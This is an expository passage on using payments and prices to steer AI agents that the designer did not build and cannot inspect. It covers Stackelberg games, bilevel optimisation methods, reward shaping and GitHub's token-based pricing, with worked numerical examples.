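# Steering Other People's AI Agents with Incentives When Their Internals Are Hidden

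## The designer, the agents and what is hidden

Incentive design is the study of how one party can change what others do by attaching payments or penalties to their choices when it cannot give them orders. Economists and control engineers developed it with taxpayers, drivers, employees and electricity customers in mind. Increasingly, the incentives are aimed at AI agents, which are programs, mostly built on large language models, that carry out long tasks for their users with little supervision. The party setting the incentives often did not build these agents and cannot inspect them, so it has to work out from their current behavior what they will do when the incentives change.

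Microsoft's code-hosting service GitHub ran into this on a large scale in 2026. Its customers had begun giving programming work to agents, and the load grew faster than the company had planned. In October 2025 it began a tenfold increase in capacity, but by February 2026 it had concluded that it needed a thirtyfold increase, according to Neowin's *GitHub pivots to 'Availability First' as AI agent surge triggers reliability crisis*. The Pragmatic Engineer's *The Pulse* also attributes the growth to agents. On August 17 traffic reached a new peak, a component in one data centre failed to scale with it, and the disruption lasted 7 hours and 47 minutes. Monthly commits (saved changes to code) had risen from 1.4 billion in April to 2.9 billion, as GitHub's *The August 17 outage, and the work ahead* reports. During the recovery, client programs that met errors in Copilot, GitHub's AI coding assistant,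 kept retrying, which added traffic to the system engineers were trying to restore.

GitHub had already changed its prices by then. Under Copilot's old plans, a quick question and an autonomous session of several hours could cost the same amount. GitHub (2026) announced that from June 1 it would charge by the token, the fragment of text that a language model reads or writes. Each plan kept its monthly price and came with a matching amount of credit. Once a company had used up its credit, it could pay for more at published rates or cap its spending. Commits doubled over a period that includes this change, but that is weak evidence about whether the charge worked, because the charge applies to Copilot's tokens and another company's agent can push a commit to GitHub without using any.

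A price like this also affects the agent indirectly. The customer gets the bill and responds by setting a budget, picking a cheaper model or rewriting the agent's instructions. For most purposes, the designer can treat the customer and agent as a single party, but doesn't know how that party will respond to the price.

### Moving first

Game theorists model such a situation as a Stackelberg game. A leader commits to a strategy, and a follower observes it and picks its best response, the strategy that gives the follower the most. The leader foresees this response and chooses its commitment accordingly. *Strategizing against No-regret Learners* (Deng, Schneider and Sivan, 2019) defines the Stackelberg equilibrium as the pair of strategies that gives the leader the most among all pairs in which the follower best-responds. In a Nash equilibrium, by contrast, nobody commits and no player can gain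 by changing only its own strategy. The leader's payoff in the Stackelberg equilibrium is never lower than in a Nash equilibrium and is often higher.

Most of this section uses one small example. An agent can do a job by method A, which checks a server every second, or by method B, which waits for the server to notify it. The agent gains $D$ more from A than from B. The leader, who runs the server, gains 1 if the agent uses B and nothing if it uses A, and offers a payment $p$ for using B. Suppose $D$ is 0.3 and the leader knows this. The agent will turn down any offer below 0.3 and accept any offer above it, and the leader keeps $1-p$ if the agent accepts. At exactly 0.3 the agent is indifferent, so the model needs a convention for breaking ties.

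Wei, Han and Fu (2026), in *Incentive Design for Multi-Agent Systems*, set out the two usual ones. Write $u$ for the leader's choice, $S(u)$ for the set of the follower's best responses to it, and $H(u,v)$ for the leader's payoff when the follower plays $v$. In a strong Stackelberg equilibrium the follower breaks ties in the leader's favour, and in a weak one it breaks them against the leader:

$$\text{strong: } \max_u \max_{v \in S(u)} H(u,v) \qquad \text{weak: } \max_u \min_{v \in S(u)} H(u,v)$$

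Under the strong convention, the leader offers 0.3 and earns 0.7. Under the weak one, the same offer earns nothing because the agent stays with A. An offer of 0.31 earns 0.69, and 0.301 earns 0.699. There is no best offer, because the leader can always earn slightly more by offering an amount closer to 0.3 but still above it.

Wei and colleagues adopt the strong convention, which they say suits followers that are willing to adopt policies that benefit the leader. This is an optimistic assumption about agents that somebody else built. Novikov (2026), in *Mechanism Design and Active Systems Theory*, a survey of the Western and Russian literatures, calls it the "benevolence hypothesis" and notes that in incentive problems an arbitrarily small bonus is enough to replace it with a guarantee. But the leader has to know where the tie lies. If it is at 0.3, the leader must know that figure to add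 a bonus of 0.01 to it.

### Committing to a rule

In the textbook Stackelberg game the leader commits to one action, such as a quantity to produce. An incentive designer needs to commit to a rule that makes the agent's payment depend on what the agent does. Suppose an agent would like to send 10 requests a minute, and sending $x$ of them costs it $(x-10)^2/2$. The leader wants it to send 6. A flat fee of any size leaves the agent at 10 for as long as it stays a customer, because the fee is the same at 6 as at 10. If the leader instead charges 4 per request, the agent minimises $(x-10)^2/2 + 4x$, and the minimum is at $x=6$. The leader can also hand back 24 each minute, however many requests the agent sends. An agent that sends 6 requests then pays nothing on balance, one that sends 7 pays 4, and one that sends 5 receives 4.

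What the leader has committed to here is a map from observed behaviour to payments. Theorists call this a reverse (or inverse) Stackelberg game. Vasileiou, Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *A No-Regret Framework for Adaptive Incentive Design*, prove that under convexity conditions a straight-line rule like the one above is all the leader needs, even with many agents. If $\ell_i$ is agent $i$'s own cost and $x^\dagger$ is the behaviour that the leader wants, the charge per unit must be

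$$p_i = -\frac{\partial \ell_i}{\partial x_i}(x^\dagger),$$

which exactly cancels what the agent would gain, at the target, from doing a little more. Among convex rules that depend only on the agent's own action and hit the same target with the same payment there, no other charges the agent less at any action. Two things in this result deserve some suspicion. The problem as posed contains no condition that the agent must prefer staying to leaving, and customers of a real service can leave. And the formula needs the agent's marginal cost at a point where the agent may never have been, which is just the sort of thing an outsider cannot see.

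Novikov traces the idea, which is older than its name, to a theorem that the Soviet mathematician Yuri Germeier published in 1971, about a game in which the first player's strategy is a function of the second player's choice. Economists working on income tax and insurance independently developed similar set-ups at about the same time. In the early 1980s the control theorist Yu-Chi Ho and colleagues treated incentives as a form of feedback, in which the leader measures behaviour and the payment corrects it, much as a thermostat corrects a temperature. Later researchers asked when a leader can bring about the behaviour it wants, and whether followers have reason to believe the rule it announces. Belief matters because much of a good rule is never applied. In the example, nobody ends up paying for a seventh request, but the agent must expect that it would have to pay if it made one.

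AI companies already post rules of this kind. *Token Economics for LLM Agents* (2026) reports that Anthropic charges 10% of the normal input price for text its servers have stored from an earlier request, and adds a 25% surcharge when the text is first stored. Sending the same long instructions twice therefore costs 1.35 times the normal price of sending them once, instead of 2 times. This gives whoever builds the agent a reason to keep the wording of those instructions fixed without Anthropic having to ask.

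### Several followers at once

When agents share a service, each agent's best action depends on what the others do, because a crowded server is slow for everyone. Once the leader announces a rule, the followers play a game among themselves, and their response to the rule is a Nash equilibrium of that game. Road tolls are the standard example. *Zeroth-Order Stackelberg Control in Combinatorial Congestion Games* (2026) models a leader that sets charges on parts of a network and a population whose traffic settles into an equilibrium under those charges. It cites the Stockholm congestion charge as a real deployment.

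*Supervised Fine-Tuning vs. In-Context Learning* (2026) applies the model to a language-model platform. The platform sets a unit price for computing, and users choose how much data to use in tailoring a language model to their needs and which method to use. Some methods need much more computing than others. Under regularity conditions, each price leads to exactly one equilibrium level of congestion, and that level falls as the price rises. A leader that cannot observe what its users want therefore still knows that raising the price will reduce congestion, though not by how much.

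Agents can have more than one equilibrium response. Suppose two agents have both met an error and each can either wait or retry at once. If both wait, the service recovers and each gets 3. If both retry, the service keeps running poorly and each gets 1. If only one retries, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. Both waiting is an equilibrium, but so is both retrying, because an agent that switched to waiting while the other retried would get 0 instead of 1. A fee of 0.5 per retry leaves both equilibria in place. A fee slightly above 1 removes the equilibrium in which both retry, so both agents wait and neither pays the fee.

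A leader that trusted the agents to find the good equilibrium would charge nothing here, while one that wanted a guarantee would charge a little over 1. Ties raise the same question on a smaller scale, and Novikov's survey treats the two together. It uses one index that scores a rule by the best outcome among all the equilibria the rule allows, and another that scores it by the worst.

Vasileiou and colleagues avoid the problem by assuming a condition called diagonal strict convexity, which guarantees a single equilibrium. Roughly, each agent's own action must affect its marginal cost more strongly than the other agents' actions do. The retry example breaks this condition in spirit, since each agent's best choice depends entirely on what the other does. A straight-line charge only adds a constant to each agent's marginal cost, so if the condition holds without a charge, it holds with any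 such charge. But the condition is on the agents' costs, so a leader who relies on it is making an unchecked assumption about their internals.

### Followers that learn

The agents so far have found their best response immediately. Real ones, or their owners, get there by trial and error, and the leader usually does not know the procedure they follow. Theorists get round this by requiring only that the procedure does reasonably well in the long run. Let an agent choose one action in each of $T$ rounds. Let $r_{i,t}$ be the payoff that action $i$ would have brought in round $t$, and $i_t$ the action that the agent actually took. Its regret is

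$$\mathrm{Reg} = \max_i \sum_{t=1}^{T} \left( r_{i,t} - r_{i_t,t} \right),$$

the gap between what the best single action would have earned over the whole period and what the agent did earn. The agent is a no-regret learner if its expected regret grows more slowly than $T$, in symbols $\mathbb{E}[\mathrm{Reg}] = o(T)$, so that the average gap per round shrinks towards zero or below. Many standard algorithms meet this requirement, among them Multiplicative Weights, which shifts probability towards the actions that have done well so far.

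Even this loose definition lets the leader put an upper limit on the agent's mistakes. Suppose the leader makes the earlier agent with $D=0.3$ the same offer $p$, above 0.3, in every round. Each time the agent uses method A, it adds $p-0.3$ to its regret. If its regret over 10,000 rounds comes to 100, it can have used A at most $100/(p-0.3)$ times. That is 2,000 times for an offer of 0.35 and 1,000 for 0.40. The higher offer also guarantees the leader more in total, 5,400 compared with 5,200. For an offer of 0.31 the limit is 10,000, which is every round, so a tiny bonus that would be enough to steer a perfect best-responder guarantees the leader nothing here.

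Deng and colleagues prove that, against any no-regret learner, a leader that repeats a suitable commitment can secure an average payoff per round as close as it likes to its Stackelberg equilibrium payoff. The result requires that the learner have no weakly dominated action, meaning one for which some alternative is always at least as good. The leader needs to know the learner's payoffs to choose the commitment, but it does not need to know the learning algorithm. The algorithm can matter if the leader wants more than its Stackelberg payoff. In some games where the learner has three or more actions, the leader can do strictly better against learners that favour whichever action has the best record to date.

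### Payments and reward shaping

Two different ways of adding to an agent's reward can be written with the same formula. Wei and colleagues write follower $i$'s reward for taking action $a$ in state $s$ as $\bar R_i(s,a) + x_i(s,a)$, where $\bar R_i$ is the follower's own reward and $x_i$ is the leader's addition.

If the agent is already trained, $x_i$ is a payment. It doesn't change the agent's weights, the numbers inside the model that training has set. The agent or its owner may or may not take the offer into account, and when the leader withdraws it, the reason to behave differently is gone. If the agent is still in training, adding $x_i$ is reward shaping. The training algorithm adjusts the agent to raise a score that now includes $x_i$, so the agent develops different habits, which it may well keep after the leader stops adding $x_i$. Shaping costs the leader no money, since the added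 term is only a number in a training program. But it requires access to the training, which GitHub doesn't have for an agent that another company built.

Some agents fall in between. An agent that keeps learning while in use, from a reward that includes the charges it pays, will weigh a charge as a price when deciding what to do and will also learn from it.

### What the leader can and cannot see

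The leader may not know an agent's utility function, learning rule or weights. The utility function records how much the agent gains from each outcome, like $D$ in the example. The learning rule is how the agent changes its behaviour in response to what has happened. A leader who had the weights could at least run copies of the agent and see how they react to a proposed price before charging it to anyone.

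What the leader can observe varies. GitHub can count the tokens that a Copilot session uses, so it observes the relevant action almost directly, but it cannot observe what the session was worth to the customer. Another operator might see only outcomes, such as response times or an outage, and be unable to tell which agent caused them. A third might see only complaints from people the agents bothered. The rule can base payments only on what the leader observes. An operator that sees only complaints can therefore penalise only complaints, and an agent may be able to reduce those without behaving any better.

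Economists call the situation moral hazard when the leader observes actions imperfectly, and adverse selection when it does not know the agents' preferences. The GitHub case is mostly adverse selection, as is the example with methods A and B, where we can calculate exactly how much the leader loses by not knowing the agents' preferences.

### What it costs not to know

Suppose the leader no longer knows $D$, and knows only that it is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1. It makes one offer $p$, which the agent accepts if $D$ is below $p$. That happens with probability $p$, and the leader then keeps $1-p$. Its expected earnings are

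$$p(1-p),$$

which is largest at $p=0.5$, where it comes to 0.25. A leader who could see $D$ would offer a hair more than $D$ every time and keep almost $1-D$, which averages 0.5. Not seeing inside the agent has cost the leader half of what it could have earned.

The missing 0.25 has two equal parts. When $D$ is below 0.5, the agent would have accepted less than it was offered. This overpayment averages 0.125 across all cases, and the agent gains what the leader loses. When $D$ is above 0.5, the agent refuses, although a higher offer would have left both of them better off. The leader loses another 0.125 on average from these refusals, which nobody gains. Raising the offer reduces the refusals but increases the overpayment.

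The loss depends heavily on how precisely the leader knows $D$. If it knows that $D$ lies between 0.25 and 0.35, it should offer 0.35. The agent always accepts this offer, and the leader earns 0.65. If the leader knew $D$ exactly, it would average 0.70, so the loss has dropped from 0.25 to 0.05. A leader that deals with the same agent many times can try to narrow the range by varying its offers and watching which ones the agent accepts.

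## Computing an incentive when the agents' goals are known

When an agent faces a single choice and the leader knows $D$, the best offer is slightly more than $D$. But most agents make a long series of choices, and each choice affects what they can do next. A payment for finishing a job at night may change what the agent does all afternoon. Even a leader that knows what the agent wants has to predict its whole plan under each set of payments, and there are usually far too many sets to try them all.

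Researchers usually model such an agent as solving a Markov decision process. At each step the agent is in some state, takes an action, collects a reward and moves to another state. The probability of each transition depends only on the current state and action. The agent's policy $\pi_\theta$ gives the probability of each action in each state, and $\theta$ stands for the policy's adjustable parameters, such as the weights of a neural network. A policy's value is its expected total reward, usually with later rewards counting for less.

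Wei and colleagues write the leader's problem as

$$\max_{x,\theta}\; V_l(\pi_\theta) - w\,C(x) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \theta_i \in \arg\max_{\theta_i'} V_i(\pi_{\theta_i'};x_i) \ \text{ for every follower } i .$$

Here $V_l$ is what the followers' behaviour is worth to the leader, $C(x)$ is the cost of the payments $x$, and $w$ is the weight the leader puts on that cost. $V_i$ is follower $i$'s value once the payments $x_i$ have been added to its own reward. The problem is bilevel because the constraint contains a maximisation for each follower. In this version the followers do not affect one another, and their combined behaviour matters only to the leader.

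### A case small enough to solve by hand

Suppose an agent runs a heavy job every day and chooses how many hours $y$ to delay it. The agent would like a delay of $a$ hours and the leader would like $t$. The leader pays $x$ per hour of delay, so the agent maximises

$$-\tfrac12 (y-a)^2 + xy .$$

The slope of this expression in $y$ is $a-y+x$, which is zero at $y=a+x$. Each extra unit of payment therefore buys one more hour. The leader maximises

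$$-\tfrac12 (y-t)^2 - \tfrac{w}{2}x^2 ,$$

where the second term is a simplified cost that depends on the rate $x$ and not on the total paid. Putting $a+x$ in place of $y$ leaves an expression in $x$ alone, which peaks at

$$x=\frac{t-a}{1+w}.$$

With $a=1$, $t=3$ and $w=1$, the best rate is 1. The agent delays the job by 2 hours, and the leader gets $-1.0$, compared with $-2.0$ if it paid nothing.

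Now suppose the leader wrongly believes that $a=0$. It sets a rate of 1.5, the agent waits 2.5 hours, and the leader gets $-1.25$. The delay is closer to the target, but the leader has paid too much for it. In general, an error of $\delta$ in the leader's estimate of $a$ reduces its payoff by $\delta^2/(2(1+w))$. An error of 0.1 has almost no effect, but an error of 2 wipes out the whole benefit of paying.

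Small mistakes lose the leader little here because the agent responds smoothly, but the loss can be very large when it doesn't. In the server example, a leader that estimates $D$ at 0.28 when it is really 0.3, and offers 0.29, loses the entire 0.7 it could have earned.

### The slope of the follower's response

The follower's response usually can't be written as a formula. The leader can still improve its payments step by step if it can calculate how a small change in them would affect its own payoff, including the effect through the follower's response. *Convergence of Learning Dynamics in Stackelberg Games* (Fiez, Chasnov and Ratliff, 2019) does this calculation with the implicit function theorem.

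Write $f(x,y)$ for the leader's payoff and $g(x,y)$ for the follower's. At the follower's best response, the slope of $g$ in $y$ is zero. If $x$ changes a little, $y$ has to move by just enough to make that slope zero again, which gives

$$\frac{dy}{dx} = -\left(\nabla^2_{yy}\, g\right)^{-1}\nabla^2_{yx}\, g .$$

The leader's total derivative adds the direct effect of $x$ to the effect through $y$:

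$$\frac{df}{dx} = \nabla_x f - \nabla^2_{xy}\, g \left(\nabla^2_{yy}\, g\right)^{-1}\nabla_y f .$$

In the delay example, $\nabla^2_{yy}g=-1$ and $\nabla^2_{yx}g=1$, so $dy/dx=1$ and the total derivative is $(t-y)-wx$. This derivative does not contain the agent's preferred delay $a$, so a leader that can observe $y$ could raise $x$ until the derivative reached zero. The leader needs $a$ only to compute $x$ before the agent has responded to any incentive.

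The leader does need to know how strongly the agent resists departing from $a$. If each departure hurt the agent twice as much, an extra unit of payment would buy only half an hour. The best rate would fall to 0.8, and the leader would get $-1.6$.

In some problems the leader can do without this too. Switzerland's grid operator pays power plants and local grid companies to support the voltage under a rule that stays fixed for long periods. Matt, Bolognani and Dörfler (2026), in *Optimal Functional Incentives for Control*, study a simplified problem of this type. The system's state follows $z_{k+1}=mz_k+bu_k$, where $u_k$ is the follower's effort, and effort costs the follower $Ru_k^2$. The leader wants the state near a target and pays for effort at a rate proportional to the current deviation. If the follower looks only one step ahead and the horizon is long, the best constant of proportionality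 is

$$\frac{Qb}{m-1},$$

where $Q$ measures how much the leader minds deviations. The follower's private cost $R$ has dropped out. A follower with higher costs makes less effort, which reduces the leader's benefit and its payments in the same proportion.

For $m=0.4$ and $b=Q=1$, the same constant is best for every $R$ above about 0.6. Below that, the constant would make the system unstable. The result doesn't hold when $m=1$, where the state stays at the target without further effort. The leader in this model also knows that the follower would do nothing without an incentive, so the only part of the follower's goal hidden from the leader is how reluctant the follower is to act.

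The general formula is hard to compute because it contains $\nabla^2_{yy}g$, the Hessian, which is the table of all second derivatives of the follower's payoff. For a policy with a million parameters, this table has a trillion entries. *BOME! Bilevel Optimization Made Easy* (Ye, Liu and colleagues, 2022) identifies solving the equation that contains the Hessian as the main computational bottleneck. Approximate methods avoid writing the table out, but they still have to multiply by it many times at every step, which is slow for large problems.

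The formula also needs the follower's response to be smooth, with a Hessian that the leader can invert. Fiez and colleagues further require the leader to learn more slowly than the follower, so that the follower has almost settled each time the leader moves. In zero-sum games, where one side's gain is the other's loss, they prove that every stable resting point of the process is a local Stackelberg equilibrium. In other games, their guarantee that the process reaches such an equilibrium applies only when it starts nearby.

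The smoothness condition fails when an agent has two options. The server agent switches from method A to method B at an offer of 0.3, and its response is flat on either side. At any offer above 0.3, lowering the offer therefore appears to save money under the formula. The leader keeps lowering its offer until it falls below 0.3, where the agent returns to method A and the leader gets nothing.

### Turning the best response into a constraint

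Ye and colleagues avoid the Hessian by changing the way the problem is written. The leader picks the payments and the followers' policies together, as if it controlled both, but it may pick only policies that are as good for the followers as their best responses. Wei and colleagues apply this to side payments:

$$\max_{x,\theta}\; V_l(\pi_\theta) - w\,C(x) \quad \text{subject to} \quad q(x,\theta) = \sum_i V_i(\pi_{\theta_i};x_i) - \sum_i V_i^*(x_i) \ge 0 ,$$

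where $V_i^*(x_i)$ is the most that follower $i$ could get under the payments. No policy can do better than that, so the gap $q$ is never above zero. It reaches zero only when every follower is getting its maximum. Ties go in the leader's favour, as in the strong Stackelberg equilibrium.

To improve the payments, the leader needs the slope of $V_i^*$ in $x$. When a payment rises, the follower collects more for what it already does, and it may also adjust its policy. Because the policy is already optimal, a small adjustment has no first-order effect on $V_i^*$. This result, Danskin's theorem, removes the Hessian from the calculation.

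The slope of a follower's value with respect to a payment is proportional to how often the follower collects that payment. The slope of the gap therefore depends on the difference between how often the planned policy would collect each payment and how often the follower's real best response would. If the plan relies on a robot visiting some cell more often than the robot would choose to, raising the payment there narrows the gap.

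At each step the algorithm moves $x$ and $\theta$ in the direction $\nabla f + \lambda\nabla q$, where $f$ is now the leader's payoff after costs and

$$\lambda = \max\left(\eta - \frac{\langle \nabla f, \nabla q\rangle}{\lVert\nabla q\rVert^2},\; 0\right).$$

The multiplier $\lambda$ ensures that the gap closes at least as fast as a minimum speed set by the constant $\eta$. If improving the leader's payoff already closes the gap fast enough, $\lambda$ is zero. Otherwise, $\lambda$ is just large enough to raise the speed to the minimum.

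In the delay example with $a=1$, the gap is $q=-(y-1-x)^2/2$. The leader starts from its ideal, a planned delay of 3 hours and no payment, with $\eta=0.5$ and a step size of 0.1. The first step raises the payment to 0.1 and lowers the planned delay to 2.9. After 22 steps, the payment is about 0.90 and the planned delay is about 2.10. They approach 1 and 2, the answer found by hand.

As the gap closes, the slope of $q$ vanishes, so $\lambda$ grows without limit. Ye and colleagues point out that the vanishing slope also makes the standard multiplier conditions for an optimum fail in this kind of problem. They instead measure progress by adding the size of the remaining gap to the improvement the leader could still make without widening it.

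Wei and colleagues prove that a closely related measure shrinks towards zero if the step size $\xi$ is small and the number of steps $K$ is large. Their bound is of order $\sqrt{\xi}+\sqrt{1/(\xi K)}$. The bound guarantees only a stationary point, where no small change helps the leader. In their example with two followers, one changes course for a payment of 1 and the other for a payment of 2. The leader gains 5 if one changes course and 6 if both do.

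The algorithm could stop at any of the four stationary points. The leader nets 4 at the one where it pays only the first follower, 3 where it pays only the second, 3 where it pays both and 0 where it pays neither.

This example also raises a doubt about the proof, which assumes that $q$ is differentiable at every step. $V_i^*$ has a kink at the payment where a follower switches plans, and the smallest payments that work, 1 and 2 here, are at these kinks. The theorem can still apply, because the steps may approach a kink without landing on it, but its assumption is least secure at the payments the leader is trying to reach. The assumption about ties also matters there. If the first follower were offered exactly 1 and kept its old plan, the leader would get $-1$ instead of 4, because in this model the leader bears the cost of every payment it offers.

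Wei and colleagues tested the algorithm on two simulated robots that cross a six-by-six grid and sometimes slip sideways. A robot earns 10 at the main goal and 8 at either of two lesser goals, and loses 5 if it enters a fire. The leader wants both robots to finish at the lesser goals, and for each robot it can attach a payment to one of these goals. Every run began with payments of 2 but with different planned policies.

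| Planned policies at the start | Final payments to robots 1 and 2 | Leader's payoff after costs |
|---|---|---|
| The robots' best responses to the initial payments | 1.62 and 1.82 | 0.07 |
| The policies that suit the leader best | 3.23 and 4.36 | 8.94 |
| Robot 1 likely to reach a lesser goal, robot 2 unlikely | 3.23 and 0.51 | 1.75 |

All three solutions satisfied the constraint to within 0.0003, so a leader that ran the algorithm once would have no warning that its solution was poor. The worst starting point was the most natural one, which is what the robots would do anyway. From there, raising the payments slightly costs the leader more but barely changes the robots' routes, so the algorithm cuts the payments. It is better to start from the behaviour the leader wants, and safer still to try several starts and keep the best result.

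### Agents that choose with some randomness

Another way to deal with sudden switches is to assume that agents don't switch suddenly. Thoma, Pasztor and colleagues (2024), in *Contextual Bilevel Reinforcement Learning for Incentive Alignment*, give the follower a small bonus for keeping its choices random. Its best policy is then unique:

$$\pi(a\mid s) \propto e^{\,Q(s,a)/\tau},$$

where $Q(s,a)$ is the value of taking action $a$ in state $s$ and acting optimally afterwards, and $\tau$ sets the amount of randomness. Better actions are more likely, but no action has a probability of exactly zero.

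With $\tau=0.05$, the server agent accepts an offer of 0.30 half the time and an offer of 0.40 about 88% of the time. The best offer is about 0.42, which earns the leader 0.53 on average, compared with 0.70 from an agent that always picks its better option. But the response now has a slope everywhere, so the leader can find the best offer by adjusting its offer in small steps.

The slope is also easy to calculate. If $A(s,a)$ is the amount by which $Q(s,a)$ exceeds the policy's average in that state, then

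$$\frac{d\pi(a\mid s)}{dx} = \frac{1}{\tau}\,\pi(a\mid s)\,\frac{\partial A(s,a)}{\partial x},$$

and no Hessian appears. Thoma and colleagues also derive the slope of $Q$. When the leader changes only the payments, this slope is the expected sum of the changes in payment along the follower's future path, with later ones counting for less. The leader wrote the payment rule, so it knows how each payment changes, and it can estimate the sum by watching what the follower does. As in the delay example, the follower's own reward has dropped out. It comes back only if the leader also alters the transitions, for instance by closing a route.

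This helps an outsider less than it seems to, because the leader still has to know $\tau$, which it can't observe directly. After each change to the payments, the leader must also observe the follower once it has almost fully adapted.

"Contextual" in the paper's title refers to circumstances the leader doesn't control, such as which of several kinds of follower it faces. The leader sets one rule for all of them. In one test, the followers were two groups of simulated households with different tastes, and the method raised social welfare by about 25% by adjusting income and sales taxes.

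In another test, a follower walked through four connected rooms to one of two goals, and the leader used small penalties to steer it through a marked cell. Thoma and colleagues compared their method, which estimates the slope from observed paths, with an older one that calculates it exactly from full knowledge of the follower's problem. The exact method scored higher in five of the nine combinations of settings they tried, the estimate in two, and they tied in the other two.

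In one of its two wins, the method using the estimate scored far higher than the exact method, 0.91 against 0.58. The exact method got stuck at a solution with few penalties, while noise in the estimate helped the other method escape after about 5,000 updates. That many updates are feasible in a simulation, but a platform could hardly change its prices 5,000 times and wait for its customers' agents to adapt each time.

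### Differentiating through the follower's learning

An older line of work doesn't assume that the follower has reached its best response. In *Learning to Incentivize Other Learning Agents* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2020), agents that are still learning can reward one another. Each agent works out how its rewards will change another agent's next policy update, and how that change will affect its own return.

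Let $\phi$ stand for the adjustable numbers in the incentive rule, and let $\beta$ be the recipient's learning rate, which sets the size of its updates. The recipient moves from $\theta$ to

$$\hat\theta = \theta + \beta\,\nabla_\theta V(\theta;\phi),$$

and the giver's return $J$ therefore changes with the rule by

$$\nabla_\phi J = \left(\nabla_\phi \hat\theta\right)^{\top}\nabla_{\hat\theta} J .$$

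The first factor, which is proportional to $\beta$, measures how the incentive shifts the update. The second measures how much the giver benefits from that shift. The giver also subtracts the cost of the rewards it gives.

A leader that looks only one update ahead can pay too little. Suppose the agent in the delay example learns gradually, closing a tenth of the distance to its best response at each update, so $\beta=0.1$. Raising the payment by 1 moves the next delay by only 0.1 hours, although it would eventually move it by a full hour. A leader that weighs only this tenth of the benefit against the full cost settles on a payment of 0.18 and gets $-1.67$, when it could have had $-1.0$. If it looked 22 updates ahead, it would count about 90% of the eventual response.

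Yang and colleagues acknowledge this kind of problem, noting that the cost can drive incentives to zero before their effect is measurable. They suggest differentiating through a series of updates to capture longer-term effects.

The main test was a game called Escape Room. An agent gets 10 points for leaving through a door, but the door opens only if enough other agents pull a lever, and each agent that pulls it loses 1 point. Agents trained by ordinary reinforcement learning got a negative total. With the new method, pairs of agents came close to the best possible total of 9, and groups of three, in which two have to pull the lever, came close to 8.

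Yang and colleagues also tried giving ordinary agents a "give reward" action. This worked in some runs and failed in others. A reward changes the recipient's behaviour only after the recipient has learned from it, which usually takes several games. So the giver's learning algorithm gets little or no feedback on whether the reward was worth giving.

The basic method uses the other agents' parameters and gradients directly. Yang and colleagues also built a variant that estimates the other agents' policies from their behaviour. It solved both versions of Escape Room, but more slowly, and it still needed the other agents' observations and rewards.

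Yang, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Adaptive Incentive Design with Multi-Agent Meta-Gradient Reinforcement Learning*, gave the same kind of gradient to a single central designer, whose position is closer to a platform's. The designer reached the known maximum in Escape Room with both five and ten agents. When they used ordinary reinforcement learning to train the designer instead, only one of eight runs succeeded, and that run used the same random seed as the search for good settings.

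The designer also set taxes in a simulated economy where agents gather materials, trade and build houses. The designer's score was productivity multiplied by equality. In one run, it quickly raised its score by taxing the most skilled agents heavily, which made incomes almost equal. The agents then worked less, and productivity reached its lowest point thousands of games later before recovering. The designer computed the effects of its taxes only one update ahead, so it could not account for this slower reaction.

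Later work has reduced what the designer needs to see. *Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2025) simplifies the gradient a designer uses to shape a single agent's reward. The simplified version needs only records of the agent's behaviour, so it also works when the designer can't compute the agent's policy gradient. But all of these methods rely on the agent continuing to learn, which a language-model agent with fixed weights does not do.

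### Followers that affect one another

When followers respond to each other as well as to the leader, the leader has to predict how their equilibrium will change. This is difficult with Nash equilibria because a game can have several unconnected ones, and a small change in payoffs can make one of them disappear.

*Deep Incentive Design with Differentiable Equilibrium Blocks* (Thoma, Piliouras and Marris, 2026) uses correlated equilibria instead. In a correlated equilibrium, a mediator picks a combination of actions at random and recommends to each agent its own action. No agent can gain by disobeying if the others obey. A game usually has many such equilibria, but they form a convex set, so the designer can select the one that spreads probability most evenly. If the agents tolerate a tiny loss from obeying, this equilibrium is differentiable with respect to the payoffs for almost all payoffs.

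A neural network trained to predict this equilibrium replaces the followers. A second network generates the incentives and learns by differentiating through the first. For each of three kinds of problem, including team contracts and machine scheduling, a single network handled games with two to sixteen actions per player. The leader has to supply every agent's payoffs.

It also has to trust that the agents will play this particular equilibrium, and an incentive's effect can depend heavily on which one they play. In the earlier example of two agents that can wait or retry after an error, the most even correlated equilibrium has each agent retrying half the time. A fee of 0.5 per retry raises that to about 58%. With the fee, an agent will obey a recommendation to retry only if the other agent is very likely to be retrying too, so the mediator has to recommend more often that both retry. A leader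 that relied on this prediction would conclude that a small fee makes congestion worse, but the same fee would change nothing if both agents were already waiting.

### The internals each method uses

*Reward-Estimated Hypergradient for Bilevel Reinforcement Learning with Black-Box Follower* (Kusaka, Kudo and colleagues, 2026) compares five earlier ways of calculating the leader's slope and finds that all of them need the follower's true reward. One of the five, the method for randomised agents, does need it in the problem the paper studies, where the leader changes the transitions, but not when the leader changes only payments.

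Kusaka and colleagues' method infers the reward from the follower's behaviour. Different rewards can produce the same behaviour but give the leader different slopes, so a reward that explains everything the follower has done may still point the leader in the wrong direction. They prove that, if the reward is a weighted sum of known features, this error cancels when the leader combines estimates from sufficiently varied transitions. In their experiments, the method performed about as well as one that had the true reward.

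| Method | Follower's rewards | Transitions | Gradients and other internals | Learning rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Implicit differentiation, Fiez and colleagues | Yes | Yes, if the task has many steps | Second derivatives of the follower's payoff | Must be faster than the leader's |
| Best response as a constraint, Wei and colleagues | Yes | Yes | First derivatives of the follower's value | No |
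| Randomised agents, Thoma and colleagues | Only if the leader changes transitions | Only if the leader changes them | The amount of randomness $\tau$ | No |
| Learning step, Yang and colleagues | Yes, to reproduce the update | No | Policy parameters and gradients, or estimates of them | Yes |
| Equilibrium network, Thoma and colleagues | Yes, for every agent | None in one-shot games | None | No |
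| Inferred reward, Kusaka and colleagues | Inferred from behaviour | Yes, or a simulator | None | No |

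## Training the incentive rule against stand-in agents

A leader that cannot calculate how agents will respond to a rule can simulate their response. It builds stand-ins, simulated agents with goals and a way of learning, and gives them a candidate rule. When the stand-ins have finished adapting, the leader scores the rule by how well the leader itself did, then tries another. Reinforcement learning automates this search by making high-scoring rules more likely to be chosen and low-scoring ones less likely.

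In the server example, the leader would try many offers between 0 and 1. A stand-in with $D=0.3$ tests methods A and B under each offer and keeps the one that gives it more. Offers just above 0.3 score best, so the leader gradually settles there. The sudden switch that defeats gradient-based methods causes little trouble here, because the leader never needs the slope of the agent's response. The leader never uses $D$ directly either, but whoever built the stand-in had to set it.

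### Making adaptation part of the environment

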